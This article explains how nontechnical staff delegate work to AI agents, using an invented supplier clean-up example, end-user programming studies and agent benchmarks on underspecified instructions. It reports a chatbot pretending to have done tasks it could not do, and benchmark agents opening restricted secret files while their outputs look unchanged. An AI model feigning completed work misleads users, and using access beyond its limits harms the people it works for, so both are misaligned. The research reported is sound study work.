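# Delegating work to AI agents in plain language when the person setting the goal is not technical

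## How a written request becomes an agent's actions

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools that can change things such as files, records, accounts and messages. Office, professional and field staff now set goals for these systems in ordinary sentences. Many are nontechnical, meaning they know the work in their own field but have no training in programming or in administering computer systems.

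People who are not professional programmers already instruct computers when they write spreadsheet formulas. Researchers call this end-user programming and have studied it for decades. A spreadsheet returns an error when it cannot parse a formula, but an agent can act on a vague request that three colleagues would interpret in three different ways.

### The parts of an agent

An agent is built around a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that takes in text and produces text. To open a file or send an email, the model needs tools, which are services and programs it can request to use, such as a calendar, a mail account or a supplier database. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), an explainer from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of receipts from a business trip, which a model without tools can read but cannot file.

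The harness is the software around the model that gives it instructions, memory and tools and runs its actions. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a United Nations University report, defines it by four jobs. It stands between the model's output and the outside world, keeps track of the work from one use of the model to the next, restricts which actions the model may take, and holds memory and the means of recovery outside the model. Anthropic's explainer lists tools separately and uses "harness" only for the instructions and guardrails, while other writers include the tools. This difference matters little to someone in a purchasing department. It matters more that the same model can do well in one harness and badly in another, which is why Liu argues that institutions should evaluate the model and harness together.

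An agent also differs from older office automation, in which a developer fixes the sequence of steps in advance. As Liu describes it, the model in an agent picks the sequence, and the developer sets only the conditions under which it may do so. The person who types the goal therefore cannot look up the steps beforehand.

### One sentence goes through the loop

In an invented example, a purchasing officer writes to an agent, "Clear out the inactive suppliers and let everyone know." The organisation has 1,200 suppliers and has not ordered from 180 of them in twelve months. Twenty-five of those 180 still have open contracts.

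An agent handles a written request in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps in Codex, OpenAI's agent for software work. The harness first combines standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and the request into a prompt, which is all the text the model receives. The model then produces either a message for the person or a request to use a tool. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the prompt, and sends the prompt back to the model. This repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until the model produces a message without requesting a tool. Many harnesses also check each requested action against permission rules before running it, and can refuse it or hold it for a person's approval. Liu notes that a harness without such checks lets destructive actions through.

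For the supplier request, the model might first ask to search the register for every supplier with no order in the past twelve months. The harness runs the search and returns 180 names. The model might then request a change to each entry, followed by an email to a staff mailing list, and finally tell the officer that the inactive suppliers are gone and the team knows. If the contracts are in a separate system, the search results won't include the 25 open ones. Unless a standing instruction or a further search brings them in, the loop can finish without the model receiving any information about contracts.

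The model does not remember the conversation between passes through the loop. Anthropic's developer guide *Agent Harness Design* (2026) explains that the harness must package past actions, tool descriptions and instructions for the model again at each turn. Once that text grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items meant to represent the conversation so far. A limit the officer typed at the start can guide the 150th change only if it is still in the text sent to the model.

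Every turn ends with a message, which Bolin points out may report finished work or ask a follow-up question. A clarification is a question that settles what the person wants or permits before the agent acts. In Anthropic's receipt example, the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, and the agent, which does not know the cap, pauses to ask whether it should fetch the expense policy. In this basic loop, a report of success is only the model's last piece of text, and no separate step compares it with the register.

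### The delegation chain

A delegation chain connects the officer to the supplier register. It is the series of people, saved instructions, agents and tools that a goal passes through before something changes.

| Link | What it contributes | In the supplier example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff member | An outcome in mind, and knowledge of the work | The purchasing officer |
| Typed request or saved instructions | The words that reach the software | Nine words |
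| The platform's default instructions | Standing text from the company that supplies the software | Perhaps a rule to ask before deleting anything |
| Main agent | A reading of all this text, and a choice of steps | Splits the job into updating the register and sending notices |
| Sub-agents | Work on one part of the task | One changes entries, another drafts the emails |
| Tools | The operations themselves | Register search, record update, email |
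| Records | The thing that changes | Supplier entries, messages in inboxes |

The officer's sentence is a small part of what the model receives. Before adding the typed request, Codex inserts a description of what the agent may touch, any instructions from the developer's settings file, further instructions gathered from several places, and a description of the folder it is working in. Each item has a role that determines how much weight it should get. Bolin lists the roles in decreasing order of priority: system, developer, user and assistant. The typed request has the user role, so instructions from the platform or from whoever configured the agent can outrank it.

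That can help the officer. Anthropic gives the example of a harness instructed never to submit expenses without the user's confirmation, which would protect an employee who forgot to ask for that check. But someone has to have written that instruction, and a limit on one part of the system does not automatically apply to the next. For instance, Codex's restrictions on its own command tool do not cover tools from other suppliers, which have to enforce their own.

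Sub-agents add another step between the written request and the actions. A sub-agent receives part of a task from another agent and usually sees only what that agent passes on, so a limit in the original request can get lost. Anthropic acknowledges that when work is split this way, the user can no longer neatly see it as a single thread of actions.

### One-off requests and saved agents

The officer's sentence is a one-off request, but staff can also save instructions as an agent that runs repeatedly and that colleagues can use. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes one such product. A member of staff describes a workflow the team often repeats, and ChatGPT helps turn the description into an agent by defining the steps, connecting tools and testing the result. The agent can then run on a schedule or answer requests in a team's chat channel. OpenAI's accounting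 team uses one to prepare parts of the month-end close. These agents run on Codex, so Bolin's account of that programmer's tool is also a fair guide to how they work.

Saving an agent usually adds a step between the request and the agent's actions, because software rewrites what the person said. Microsoft's *Create an agent in Copilot Chat*, a training page, tells business users with no programming background that they need only describe an agent's purpose. The Agent Builder feature then converts the description into structured instructions. According to Microsoft's documentation, the agent's name, description and instructions all update as the conversation goes on. The person who saves an agent may therefore never have written the instructions it follows, and has to read them to know whether they kept the intended meaning.

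When someone shares an agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot, only the owner can edit it. Suppose the purchasing officer saves the supplier clear-out as a monthly job and defines "inactive" by order date alone. The same mistake about open contracts can then recur every month, including when a colleague who doesn't know the officer's definition starts the run. But the owner can correct the definition once for everybody, whereas a correction to a one-off request doesn't carry over to the next person, who starts from an empty box.

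### How common this is

Microsoft has published the largest numbers, which are more often counts of agents and companies than of people. According to Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026), the number of active agents in its workplace software grew fifteenfold in the year to March 2026, and eighteenfold in large enterprises. An agent counts as active if a person used it on at least one day in a 28-day period, or if it completed one run on its own, so an agent that someone tried once counts the same as one that a whole department depends on. The growth multiples also depend heavily on how low the starting point was.

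*Cyber Pulse*, a Microsoft security report, found that over 80% of Fortune 500 companies had active agents built with Microsoft's low-code and no-code tools in November 2025. A company counted if it had at least one agent that was used at least once in 28 days. Microsoft says on the report's press page that nontechnical employees created many of these agents. This may well be true, but the usage data behind the 80% figure can't confirm it, because they record which tool produced an agent and whether anyone used it, not its creator's job. *Cyber Pulse* also reports that 29% of employees have used unsanctioned agents for work, a figure based on a survey of data security professionals rather than employees in general.

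Microsoft also surveyed 20,000 workers in ten countries who already used AI. It classes 16% of them as advanced users, who report using agents for complex or multi-step work, redesigning workflows and taking part in shared AI practices. About 36% of these advanced users work in IT roles. The 16% figure is too high as an estimate for the whole workforce because the survey excluded people who don't use AI, though it may also leave out people who direct agents but don't have the other two habits.

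The best independent evidence covers AI in general, not agents specifically. *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed US adults by the research group Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos, using a panel recruited by random sampling of addresses. One in five said that AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to hand to a coworker or contractor. Among people whose work includes maintaining records, as in the supplier example, 25% used AI for it, the lowest share of the ten tasks in the survey. That share counts someone who pastes a list into a chatbot and copies the answer back the same as someone whose agent edits the database.

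Two further surveys do cover agents. Section, which published *The AI Proficiency Report* (2026), sells AI training and so has an interest in finding a shortage of skill. Only 16% of workers in its survey said they use the agentic tools they have access to, and 13% reported building AI automations. Fewer than one in ten could say even roughly what an agent is, which casts some doubt on the other two answers and on any survey of whether people use agents. McKinsey, the consulting firm, surveyed 1,719 respondents about their organisations. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, a trade-press account of the survey, 12% reported scaling up agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. Agents have therefore spread beyond programming teams, at least in the firms that answered.

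None of these figures covers only nontechnical staff who direct agents that can change records. Most likely, these staff are a minority of workers in 2026, even fewer build their own agents, and the number of agents available to them is growing very quickly.

### What the sentence leaves open

A request is underspecified when it lacks information needed to tell what the person wants, what the task concerns, or what limits apply. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents on incomplete instructions, sorts this information into goal, context and constraint. The goal is the result the person wants, including what counts as finished. Context is the things and sources the task concerns. Constraints set which actions the agent may take, what it may open, whose approval it needs, and what it must preserve.

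Each kind of information can be missing or ambiguous, meaning present but open to several readings. One task is to give an exact count of the lines in a file. In the ambiguous version, the request is for a suitable summary, and in the version with the goal missing, the request includes the file's name but not what to produce. The tasks come from technical benchmarks and include setting directory permissions and reporting on access logs, but the same distinctions apply easily to office work.

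Applied to the purchasing officer's nine words, they produce a long list of questions.

- On the goal: does "clear out" mean deleting the entries, moving them to an archive, or blocking new orders? What should the notice tell people, and does it go out before the change or after it?
- On context: does "inactive" mean no order in twelve months, or in some other period? Does a supplier with an open contract count as inactive? Which register is the authoritative one, if purchasing and finance each keep a list? Is "everyone" the purchasing team, the whole staff, or the suppliers themselves?
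- On constraints: may the agent delete anything at all? Must the organisation keep old supplier records for audit or tax? Does someone have to approve the list first? May the agent write to people outside the organisation?

"Clear out", "inactive" and "everyone" are ambiguous. The officer also did not specify which register to use or give any of the constraints. Just three readings of "clear out", three of "everyone" and two answers on the contracts already make eighteen different jobs. Some of these include side effects, which are changes the officer did not ask for and would not have wanted, such as a removal notice emailed to a supplier with a live contract.

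The officer doesn't have to supply all the answers. Huang and colleagues define the three kinds by the role that information plays, not by where it appears, so a saved instruction or a tool's description can fill a gap in the typed sentence. They also score completion (whether the agent finished the task) separately from compliance (whether it kept within the limits). An agent must do both to succeed, and the limits include those that the request left out. If the organisation's rule is that suppliers with open contracts stay on the register, an agent that archives all 180 suppliers and sends the notice may well have completed the task, but it has broken the rule for the 25 with open contracts.

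## What people without programming training leave out of instructions

The purchasing officer's nine-word instruction left open what "inactive" meant, which register to use and whether the agent could delete anything. People leave out much the same things even when they have hours to write and an experimenter has told them to be thorough, so haste alone doesn't explain the omissions. Researchers were documenting this by the 1970s, partly to find out whether ordinary English could replace programming languages.

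### Instructions for a new clerk

The early experiment closest to delegated office work is in Miller's *Natural language programming* (1981). Miller paid 14 college students with no programming experience to imagine themselves as file clerks in a personnel office. For each of six requests from management, they had to write a procedure that somebody else, such as a new clerk, could follow.

The imaginary company kept three files. The salary and personal files were sorted by employee name, but the job file was sorted by employee number, so anyone looking up a job title by name first had to find the number in the personal file. The students had half an hour of training, which stressed detail and especially the basis for making decisions. They had to write at least five steps per request and averaged about four hours on the whole exercise.

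Miller then counted the necessary actions that were missing from the instructions.

| Request | Files needed | Actions omitted, all 14 students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| List photographers rated superior | 1 | 1 |
| List staff earning over $8 an hour who are over 50 | 2 | 1 |
| List staff aged 64 or more with 20 or more years' experience | 2 | 13 |
| List technicians earning $6 an hour or more, and unmarried staff earning less than $6 | 3 | 54 |
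| List the wages due for the last pay period | 1 | 17 |
| Enter a new employee's details | 3 | 16 |

The students left out almost nothing on the two easiest requests, so it is an overstatement to say that nontechnical people can't write complete instructions. On the fourth request, they omitted an average of nearly four actions each, in answers about 145 words long, some sixteen times the length of the officer's sentence. One of the most common omissions was the step from one file to another. The officer's request has a similar gap, because the open contracts are in a different system from the supplier register and the officer gives no indication of where to find them.

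What students left out of the wage request is more surprising, because the task needed only one file and the calculation was hours times hourly pay. Most of the omissions were either the step of finding a figure, such as the hourly pay, or the multiplication itself, which was the point of the task. Miller thought that people see a familiar action as a single unit and are unwilling to spell out its steps or careless about doing so. Almost all the students were reluctant to write detailed steps. They said they were used to following procedures, not specifying them, and that these problems needed little explanation.

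Miller could not tell whether the students knew the missing steps and failed to write them down, or had never worked them out. They started typing soon after seeing each problem and hardly edited what they wrote, which fits either explanation. When an agent asks about a missing step, a person who knows the step can supply it, but a person who has never thought about, for example, suppliers with open contracts has to make a decision on the spot.

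The students wrote even less about conditions, and seldom gave an instruction that controlled which step came next. When they did, it was usually an "if" followed by an action. No student wrote what to do when the condition wasn't met, or how to detect an exception. Miller compared these requests with programs by Stanford students who were also fairly new to specifying procedures. About 22% of the commands in those programs controlled what happened next, against 9% and 3% in the experiment's two groups of requests. Programmers have to write some of these commands because the language requires them, so the gap doesn't show that the Stanford students were more careful.

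The students' instructions also relied on context. In 42% of references to files, records and other data, a reader needed information from outside the step to know which one the student meant. For 24%, the reader had to go back further than the previous step or draw an inference from the problem. Miller thought 42% was probably an underestimate. Students also tended to give a value without naming the item it belonged to, as in "more than 8 dollars an hour" with no mention of the wage entry. All 84 procedures together used only 610 different words, so vocabulary was not the difficulty.

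Two habits of phrasing carry over directly to agents. The students nearly always described operations on whole groups of records, such as making a list of all employees over 50, and seldom described what to do with one record at a time. "Clear out the inactive suppliers" has the same form, which leaves no natural place to mention the one supplier that needs different treatment. People also tend to put the main action first and add qualifications afterwards. Miller made up an example about packing large red Christmas decorations twelve to a box, in which the instruction to pack only unbroken ones comes last. Someone who followed each line as they read it would already have packed the broken ones. An agent normally receives the whole request before it acts, so a late qualification does less harm, provided the person remembers it before pressing send.

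### "And", "or" and "not"

Some omissions involve short words such as "or" and "not". In an earlier experiment, *Programming by non-programmers* (1974), people without programming experience arranged English commands into programs that sorted names. They did worse when the sorting condition joined two tests with "or" rather than "and", and when a test was negative, such as picking out names that lacked a given letter.

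The fourth clerk request, which had 54 omissions, also contained an "or". But it required all three files as well, so the count can't show how many of the omissions were due to the "or".

"And" causes a different problem, because in everyday English it can either narrow a group or add two groups together. Suppose the officer writes, "Archive the inactive and duplicate suppliers." There are 180 inactive suppliers and, say, 40 duplicate entries, 10 of which belong to inactive suppliers. Someone who adds the groups together will archive 210 entries, while someone who narrows them will archive only the 10 that are both inactive and duplicate. I suspect most colleagues would choose 210, as would most current language models.

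Negation is easier to get wrong. "Don't email suppliers who are inactive or under contract" is clear enough, but in "email everyone who isn't inactive or under contract," it is unclear whether "isn't" applies to both conditions. If it does, suppliers under contract get no email, but if it applies only to "inactive," all of them get one.

### Rules that keep running

Since the 2010s, many people without programming training have automated tasks with trigger-action rules. A service such as IFTTT (short for "if this, then that") lets someone connect a calendar to a lamp, or an inbox to a spreadsheet, by filling in the two halves of a rule. These rules are a useful comparison for saved agents because both run later, when their author may not be watching.

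*Supporting mental model accuracy in trigger-action programming* (Huang and Cakmak, 2015) distinguishes between events and states, either of which can follow the word "if". An event happens at a moment, as when a contract expires. A state lasts for a while, as when a supplier has no contract. Actions also differ in how long they last. Sending an email is instantaneous, printing a long report is extended (it takes time and then ends by itself), and blocking an account is sustained (it stays in force until something reverses it). In the paper's two user studies, people interpreted the behaviour of rules inconsistently and made errors when building rules to produce a desired behaviour.

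An invented rule for the supplier register shows how this goes wrong: "If a supplier has had no orders for twelve months, block it."

If the software treats the first half as an event, it acts at the moment a supplier passes the twelve-month mark. The 180 inactive suppliers passed that mark before the officer switched the rule on, so the software blocks none of them. The officer sees no error message and may assume the clean-up is done.

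Now suppose the software treats it as a state and checks the register every night. On the first night it blocks all 180, including the 25 with open contracts. It also blocks a firm that the organisation registered that morning, because a firm with no orders has had none for twelve months. The next day a colleague needs something from one of the 25, lifts the block and submits an order, which waits for a manager's approval. That night the register still shows no recent order, so the software blocks the supplier again. The rule never lifts a block, so the supplier stays blocked until somebody notices.

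The officer wanted neither result. To get the intended one, the officer would also have to specify that the rule covers suppliers already past the mark, that new firms and open contracts are exempt, and how long a colleague's decision to unblock someone should hold. *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (Brackenbury et al., 2019) sorts faults in such rules into ten classes, related to control flow (which steps run, and in what order), timing, and users' inaccurate expectations. A fault of expectation may be invisible in the rule's text, because the person has misunderstood what the software does with correctly written instructions.

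Better wording helps less than one might hope. Zancanaro and colleagues (2022) observed that "when" and "while" helped people tell events from states. But *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible*, a study of 85 non-programmers, found that people preferred "when" for events, though it may not help them identify events any better than "if". Zancanaro and colleagues also found some evidence that people spotted rules that would not produce the desired situation more accurately after receiving an explicit description of how the software evaluates and activates rules. For a saved agent, that would mean telling the officer when the job runs and which suppliers it will pick up on the first run.

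### What people think an assistant can do

With language models, people no longer have to fit a request into a two-part rule, but they also lose most of the visible clues to what the software can do. A text box looks the same whether or not the system behind it can open a contract database.

Early research on prompting found that non-experts expected a plain description of the behaviour they wanted to be enough. According to the summary in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025), these users attributed failures to the limits of the model rather than the prompt. Users who believe this have little reason to add the missing detail.

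O'Brien and colleagues looked for mistaken expectations in real conversations with a free chatbot from April 2023 to May 2024. The chatbot could only take in and return text. It could not browse the web, open uploaded files, run code or remember an earlier conversation, so a user who pasted a link and asked it to fetch data from the page was relying on an ability it did not have. The researchers used a language model to screen 11,429 conversations about the programming language Python, then checked the 754 it flagged by hand. They found at least one of eight such expectations in 450 conversations, about 4% of those screened.

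The chatbot's replies often made matters worse. It sometimes refused plainly, sometimes gave a qualified answer, and sometimes pretended to have done what the user asked. Plain refusals appeared in only a minority of the 450 conversations, and among the most frequent misconceptions, they were rarest where the chatbot could most easily pretend. For example, a user who pastes a link and gets back a plausible summary doesn't find out about the mistake.

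These conversations are only a rough guide to office staff in 2026. The users were anonymous, all of them were asking about code, and some may have been testing the chatbot on purpose, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. Many current agents can also browse, run code and open files. This makes it harder to guess what a particular agent can do, because an expectation can be right for one product and wrong for another with a nearly identical screen. Mistaken expectations also lead people to leave out information. If the officer believes the agent can see the contracts system, they have no reason to mention contracts.

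### Thirty-one people try an agent for the first time

Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), of Carnegie Mellon University, watched people meet these difficulties with agents that take actions in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*. They began by reviewing 102 products marketed as AI agents. According to the paper's web summary, companies offered 87 of them for finding and condensing information, 33 for creating things such as slides or websites, and 31 for operating other software, with some products in more than one group.

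They then chose one task for each group. The tasks were to plan a three-day holiday with flights and accommodation, make slides for a ten-minute talk that the participant would be willing to give, and work out how to spend $2,000 on the participant's own development. The 31 participants ranged in age from 18 to over 65, and 23 were men. Most used chatbots often, but none had used an agent. In an hour-long video call, each person spent 20 minutes on each of two tasks while thinking aloud, and was then interviewed. They used either Operator, an OpenAI agent that works through a web browser, or Manus, a general-purpose agent with its own browser, files and command line. The interviewer asked what participants thought was happening but gave no instructions on the task.

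Most people completed both tasks reasonably well, and they liked the agents. On a standard usability questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, average ratings ranged from 69.8 for Operator to 90.6 for Manus, both on the slides task. Participants judged the agents generously even when a task failed, which Shome and colleagues think may partly reflect novelty. An office that evaluates its agents by asking staff whether they like them could therefore overlook failures.

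The researchers also identified five barriers. The first was that people had a poor idea of what the agents could do, how much detail a request needed and what their own role was. This led to what Shome and colleagues call "prompt gambling", in which a user hesitates over a request for fear of starting a lot of unnecessary work. Some participants responded by writing very detailed requests. Others thought they had to give the agent one step at a time, so they typed only the first step. The agent treated that step as the whole task and went ahead, which left those users feeling trapped.

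These participants typed only the first step of a plan they had in mind, meaning to give the rest later. Their experience with chatbots may have misled them, since doing this is reasonable with a chatbot, where the user can easily send another message.

The effort of communicating was another barrier. One participant, P16, said of information that is obvious to a person that "it doesn't think to ask, and you don't think to tell it". Others knew what they wanted but could not put it into words. Many wanted to choose their own flights because their preferences depended on one another. The best departure time, for example, might change with the number of stops or the frequent-flyer miles. For slides, they wanted "better images" or less text but doubted that they could explain their criteria to the agent. People also struggled to find the important points in the agents' long, uniform progress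 logs.

The agents also tended to assume that users wanted little involvement, though some participants wanted a partner to think with and others wanted the job done for them. One person asked for slides about bats and received photographs with hardly any text. The request left out that the speaker knew little about bats and would need something to say. When a result was wrong, several participants thought it quicker to start again than to ask for a correction, and some wished for a pause or stop button.

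Trust was a separate barrier. Agents asked for account passwords before showing they could do anything useful, and they made choices without asking people what they preferred. One participant complained that the agent never asked whether the hotel room should have one bed or two. When Operator asked people to take over the browser and sign in to Google Slides, some thought they were being asked to make the slides themselves.

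The last barrier was that the agents were poor at judging their own progress and limits. Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website's bot detection blocking the agent. Operator generally froze without showing an error message. Many users didn't notice that anything had failed, and others blamed the website, their computer's security settings or themselves. Users who don't know that the agent failed, or why, can easily rewrite a request that was already adequate or give up on one that needed only one more fact.

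This study has the best match between people and tools of any in this section, but its tasks were very different from a purchasing office's. Shome and colleagues chose tasks they had already checked were simple and doable. The results were itineraries, spending plans and slides, where a wrong guess wastes some time, rather than changes to shared records. The participants were all in the United States, relatively young and mostly used to chatbots, so staff with less experience may struggle more. The researchers report most difficulties as themes and don't count how many people typed only a first step. They also had no comparison group using a chatbot, so they can't tell which barriers are new to agents.

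The study also tested older products. OpenAI has since folded Operator into ChatGPT's agent, and a browser freezing in the study is weak evidence that a current one would. How hard it is for people to know what to include probably depends less on the product. Better models can guess more of what people usually want, but whether this participant needs speaking notes about bats depends on the participant's own circumstances.

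### Three months with a mentor

Practice helped in one case that MIT Lincoln Laboratory describes. Joshua Lynch, a US Air Force cadet who had never written code, set out to build an application for a tactical team by describing what he wanted to Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Laura Niss, a researcher at the laboratory, mentored him and observed how his view of the technology changed.

The plan included target recognition and managing battlefield communications. After three months, Lynch had a prototype that analysed tactical maps and produced mission-planning documents. He had cut back the original plan because of limits in the chatbots and the time available, and he spent most of the project learning to recognise and work around those limits. The chatbots often changed unrelated parts of the code, and Lynch found it important to break a problem into small parts, frame each question clearly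 and bring the conversation back when it drifted.

That lesson seems to contradict the Carnegie Mellon result, where people who gave an agent one step at a time got stuck. The difference is probably who controlled the next step. Lynch worked mostly in ordinary chat windows and could check each answer before going on, whereas an agent given only the first step may treat it as the entire goal. Someone who wants to work in stages with an agent can describe the whole job first and then ask it to stop after the first stage.

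Lynch also didn't realise that the finished application sent documents to a Gemini model for analysis. He thought it read them on his own computer. That is a serious mistake with military documents, and taking more care over the wording would not have reliably prevented it, because people don't write "keep these files on this machine" when they believe the files never leave it. Niss concluded that such tools are useful for prototypes and for helping nontechnical experts explain a problem to technical ones.

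Lynch was one motivated person who had a mentor and took AI courses during the project. Neither his case nor the studies above cover ordinary staff directing agents to work on their own organisation's live records.

### When leaving things out makes sense

People leave things out of instructions because readers can usually fill them in. Miller showed about two dozen people without programming training a fragment of one student's procedure, with the instruction to check whether a person was over 50 and, if so, write the name on a list. When Miller asked what they would do if the person was not over 50, nearly all answered that of course you check the next person, and they granted that this was just what one always does. Miller also pointed out that shampoo bottles carry the instruction to rinse and repeat, and most people know to stop without being told when.

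On this view, the students' procedures were efficient messages to a reader who could fill the gaps. Writing out every "otherwise" would have made them longer, duller and perhaps harder to follow. This is a good argument, and it has grown stronger since 1981. Miller thought that a computer able to work out such implications was far in the future, if it was possible at all. Current language models do it routinely, and nobody needs to tell an agent to move on to the next supplier.

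The agent lacks knowledge that exists only in one workplace. A colleague who has spent three years in purchasing knows that finance keeps a second register, that "everyone" means the eleven people on the purchasing team, and that a supplier that seems inactive may still hold a contract for emergency repairs. They learned this from meetings, old mistakes and conversations at the next desk. An agent has only its training, the text that the harness sends it and whatever its tools return. If none of those contains the fact about emergency repairs, even a more capable model can only guess, though its guess may be more plausible.

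The person writing the request can't easily separate the two kinds of knowledge, since "check the next one" and "leave the repair firm alone" can feel equally obvious. Writing to an agent as though to a new colleague is common and sensible advice, but it does not guarantee complete instructions. Miller's students were writing for such a newcomer and had been told to be detailed, yet between them they left out 102 actions.

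## Which details to write down first

The purchasing officer may have only a few minutes, so theதfirst details to write down are the ones that do the most damage when they are missing. AM-Bench, the largest test so far, from October 2026, suggests starting with the limits on what the agent may open, change or send. Agents that lacked this information usually finished the job but broke the rules.

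### Removing one kind of information at a time

Huang and colleagues adapted 48 tasks from two existing benchmarks and wrote each one in seven versions. One version gave the agent everything it needed. In each of the other six, the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing, and the rest changed as little as possible. Five models (two from DeepSeek, two from OpenAI, and GLM-5.3) ran every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. About half the tasks involve reports, documents or planning, such as sorting email or reviewing expenses. Most of the others are technical, such as repairing a network connection.

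After each run, software checked the output and the log of the agent's actions against the full version of the task.

| Information in the task | Completion | Compliance | Success (both) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully specified | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
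| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Each incomplete version did a lot of harm, lowering success on at least 45 of the 48 tasks, but the failures differed. When the goal was missing, 80% of runs broke no rule and left the work unfinished, which a person would probably notice. When the context was ambiguous, agents searched more, using an average of 181,000 tokens (the small chunks of text that models process and that suppliers usually charge for), compared with 107,000 for the full version.

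Choosing the model that does best on complete instructions doesn't make up for missing details. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna had the highest success rates on the complete instructions but the lowest across the six incomplete versions. No model succeeded when the constraints were missing.

Results also varied from one attempt to the next. When the goal was ambiguous, a given pairing of model and harness succeeded at least once in three tries on 39.7% of tasks, but all three times on only 10.8%. So one good trial run is weak evidence that a saved agent with vague instructions will work every month.

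### Why the work looks finished

Agents completed slightly more tasks with the constraints missing than with full instructions. A constraint is seldom a step in the job, so an agent can often finish without knowing it. One task was to find three meeting slots across time zones and draft an invitation. An agent that doesn't know certain files are off limits can still read the calendars, write the invitation and submit it. Without the goal, it wouldn't know to write an invitation.

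When the constraints were missing, 77.5% of runs finished the task but broke at least one rule, and another 17.8% broke a rule without finishing. The remaining 4.7% kept the rules but didn't finish.

The output may not show that the agent broke the rules. In another task, one of the DeepSeek models wrote a report on website traffic, using two of the harnesses. It ran twelve times, half with the full version and half with ambiguous constraints, and all twelve reports were identical byte for byte. Huang and colleagues counted five runs that had broken the rules, including one in which the agent opened a security file containing secret material. Similarly, an officer who looks only at the list of archived suppliers can't tell whether the agent also opened their bank details.

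### What answers could have recovered

Some agents asked for the missing information but got no reply, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much replies would have helped. For each run in which the agent asked, they replaced the result with the average result of the same model and harness on the full version of that task. They left the results of the other runs unchanged.

| Information in the task | Runs that asked | Success observed | Estimated success with answers |
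| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 11.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 15.6% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 5.8% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraint missing | 4.9% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The gain for missing constraints is small because agents rarely asked questions, although answers would have helped. They asked in 4.9% of those runs, and the matching full versions succeeded 64.8% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives about 3.2 percentage points.

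The estimate is probably optimistic. It assumes that the person supplies all the missing details and that the agent then works as well as if it had known them from the start. It also doesn't count any rules the agent broke before asking.

If the officer forgets to say what the result should be, the agent may ask. It is much less likely to ask about a forgotten limit.

### How much the zero depends on the design

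The 0% success rate needs careful reading, because Huang and colleagues scored these agents against rules the agents had never received. The researchers also gave the agents access to restricted tools and, at least in the published scheduling example, encouraged the agents to use them.

The full version of that task forbids opening protected profiles and "validation packets". The description of the packet tool also warns that the packet exposes protected credentials and isn't needed. The version with missing constraints drops both warnings, says the packet is for this task, and tells the agent to use any validation material that appears useful. An agent that opens the packet is following its instructions, and a careful temporary worker might well do the same. The zero is therefore weak evidence of how often an agent would break an unstated rule when the request doesn't encourage it to.

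The version with ambiguous constraints is a somewhat fairer test. It still bans clearly secret material, but presents the restricted tools as part of making the final submission. Agents followed the rules in 46.6% of those runs.

Two other design choices have less effect on the results for constraints. Each run was limited to 300 seconds, and between 3.9% and 9.5% of runs reached that limit, depending on the version. Excluding those runs raises success on the full version to 79.2% and leaves the zero unchanged. The lack of replies mainly affects the results for goals, because an agent that sensibly stopped to ask a question was counted as not having finished. The 12.5% for missing goals is therefore too low for an office where somebody answers.

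The design also favours actions that read information over actions that change something. In the published examples, agents typically broke the rules by opening restricted material, but a wrong deletion or email is a bigger risk for the purchasing officer.

Even so, the results show that agents didn't work out the limits for themselves. They usually used any available tool whose description sounded relevant. Offices can easily create the same conditions. An agent connected to someone's account may be able to open far more than the task requires, and whoever wrote the tool descriptions may not know the organisation's rules.

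Compliance with limits was a more encouraging 98.7% on the full version, where the request and the tool descriptions stated them clearly, so a sentence about limits is probably worth writing. Huang and colleagues advise users to state limits first, but they haven't tested whether following this advice improves results.

### Vague details and absent ones

In AM-Bench, missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information did for all three kinds of information. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse in tasks from a simulated software company. Google's Gemini 3 Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts on 29.6% of tasks when details were deleted, but on only 19.2% when they were replaced with vague phrases.

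In Pu and colleagues' example, a request to colour a spreadsheet's header cells sky blue, with the exact colour code, becomes one for "a specific shade of blue". That phrase gives the agent more information than deleting the detail would, so the lower score is surprising. They suggest that vague references such as "the file" often lead agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, whereas a missing detail may be easier to notice. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on results from one model, and they don't count how often agents made such assumptions.

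Both findings can be right, partly because the two teams removed different amounts of information. Huang and colleagues weakened a whole kind of information, including clues in the tool descriptions, so their ambiguous versions kept some useful information that was lost in the versions with details missing. Pu and colleagues removed only one or two details from prompts that were otherwise quite full, so the agent had more information left to use.

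Unanswered questions also help explain the difference. Agents in AM-Bench asked more than twice as often when the goal was missing as when it was ambiguous, but got no credit for asking. When the estimate includes answers to their questions, missing goals do better than ambiguous ones, at 36.6% against 31.6%. This fits the idea that people and agents can deal with a gap they can see. Answers narrow the difference for missing context without reversing it, and they change almost nothing for missing constraints, because an agent has little reason to notice that a rule is absent.

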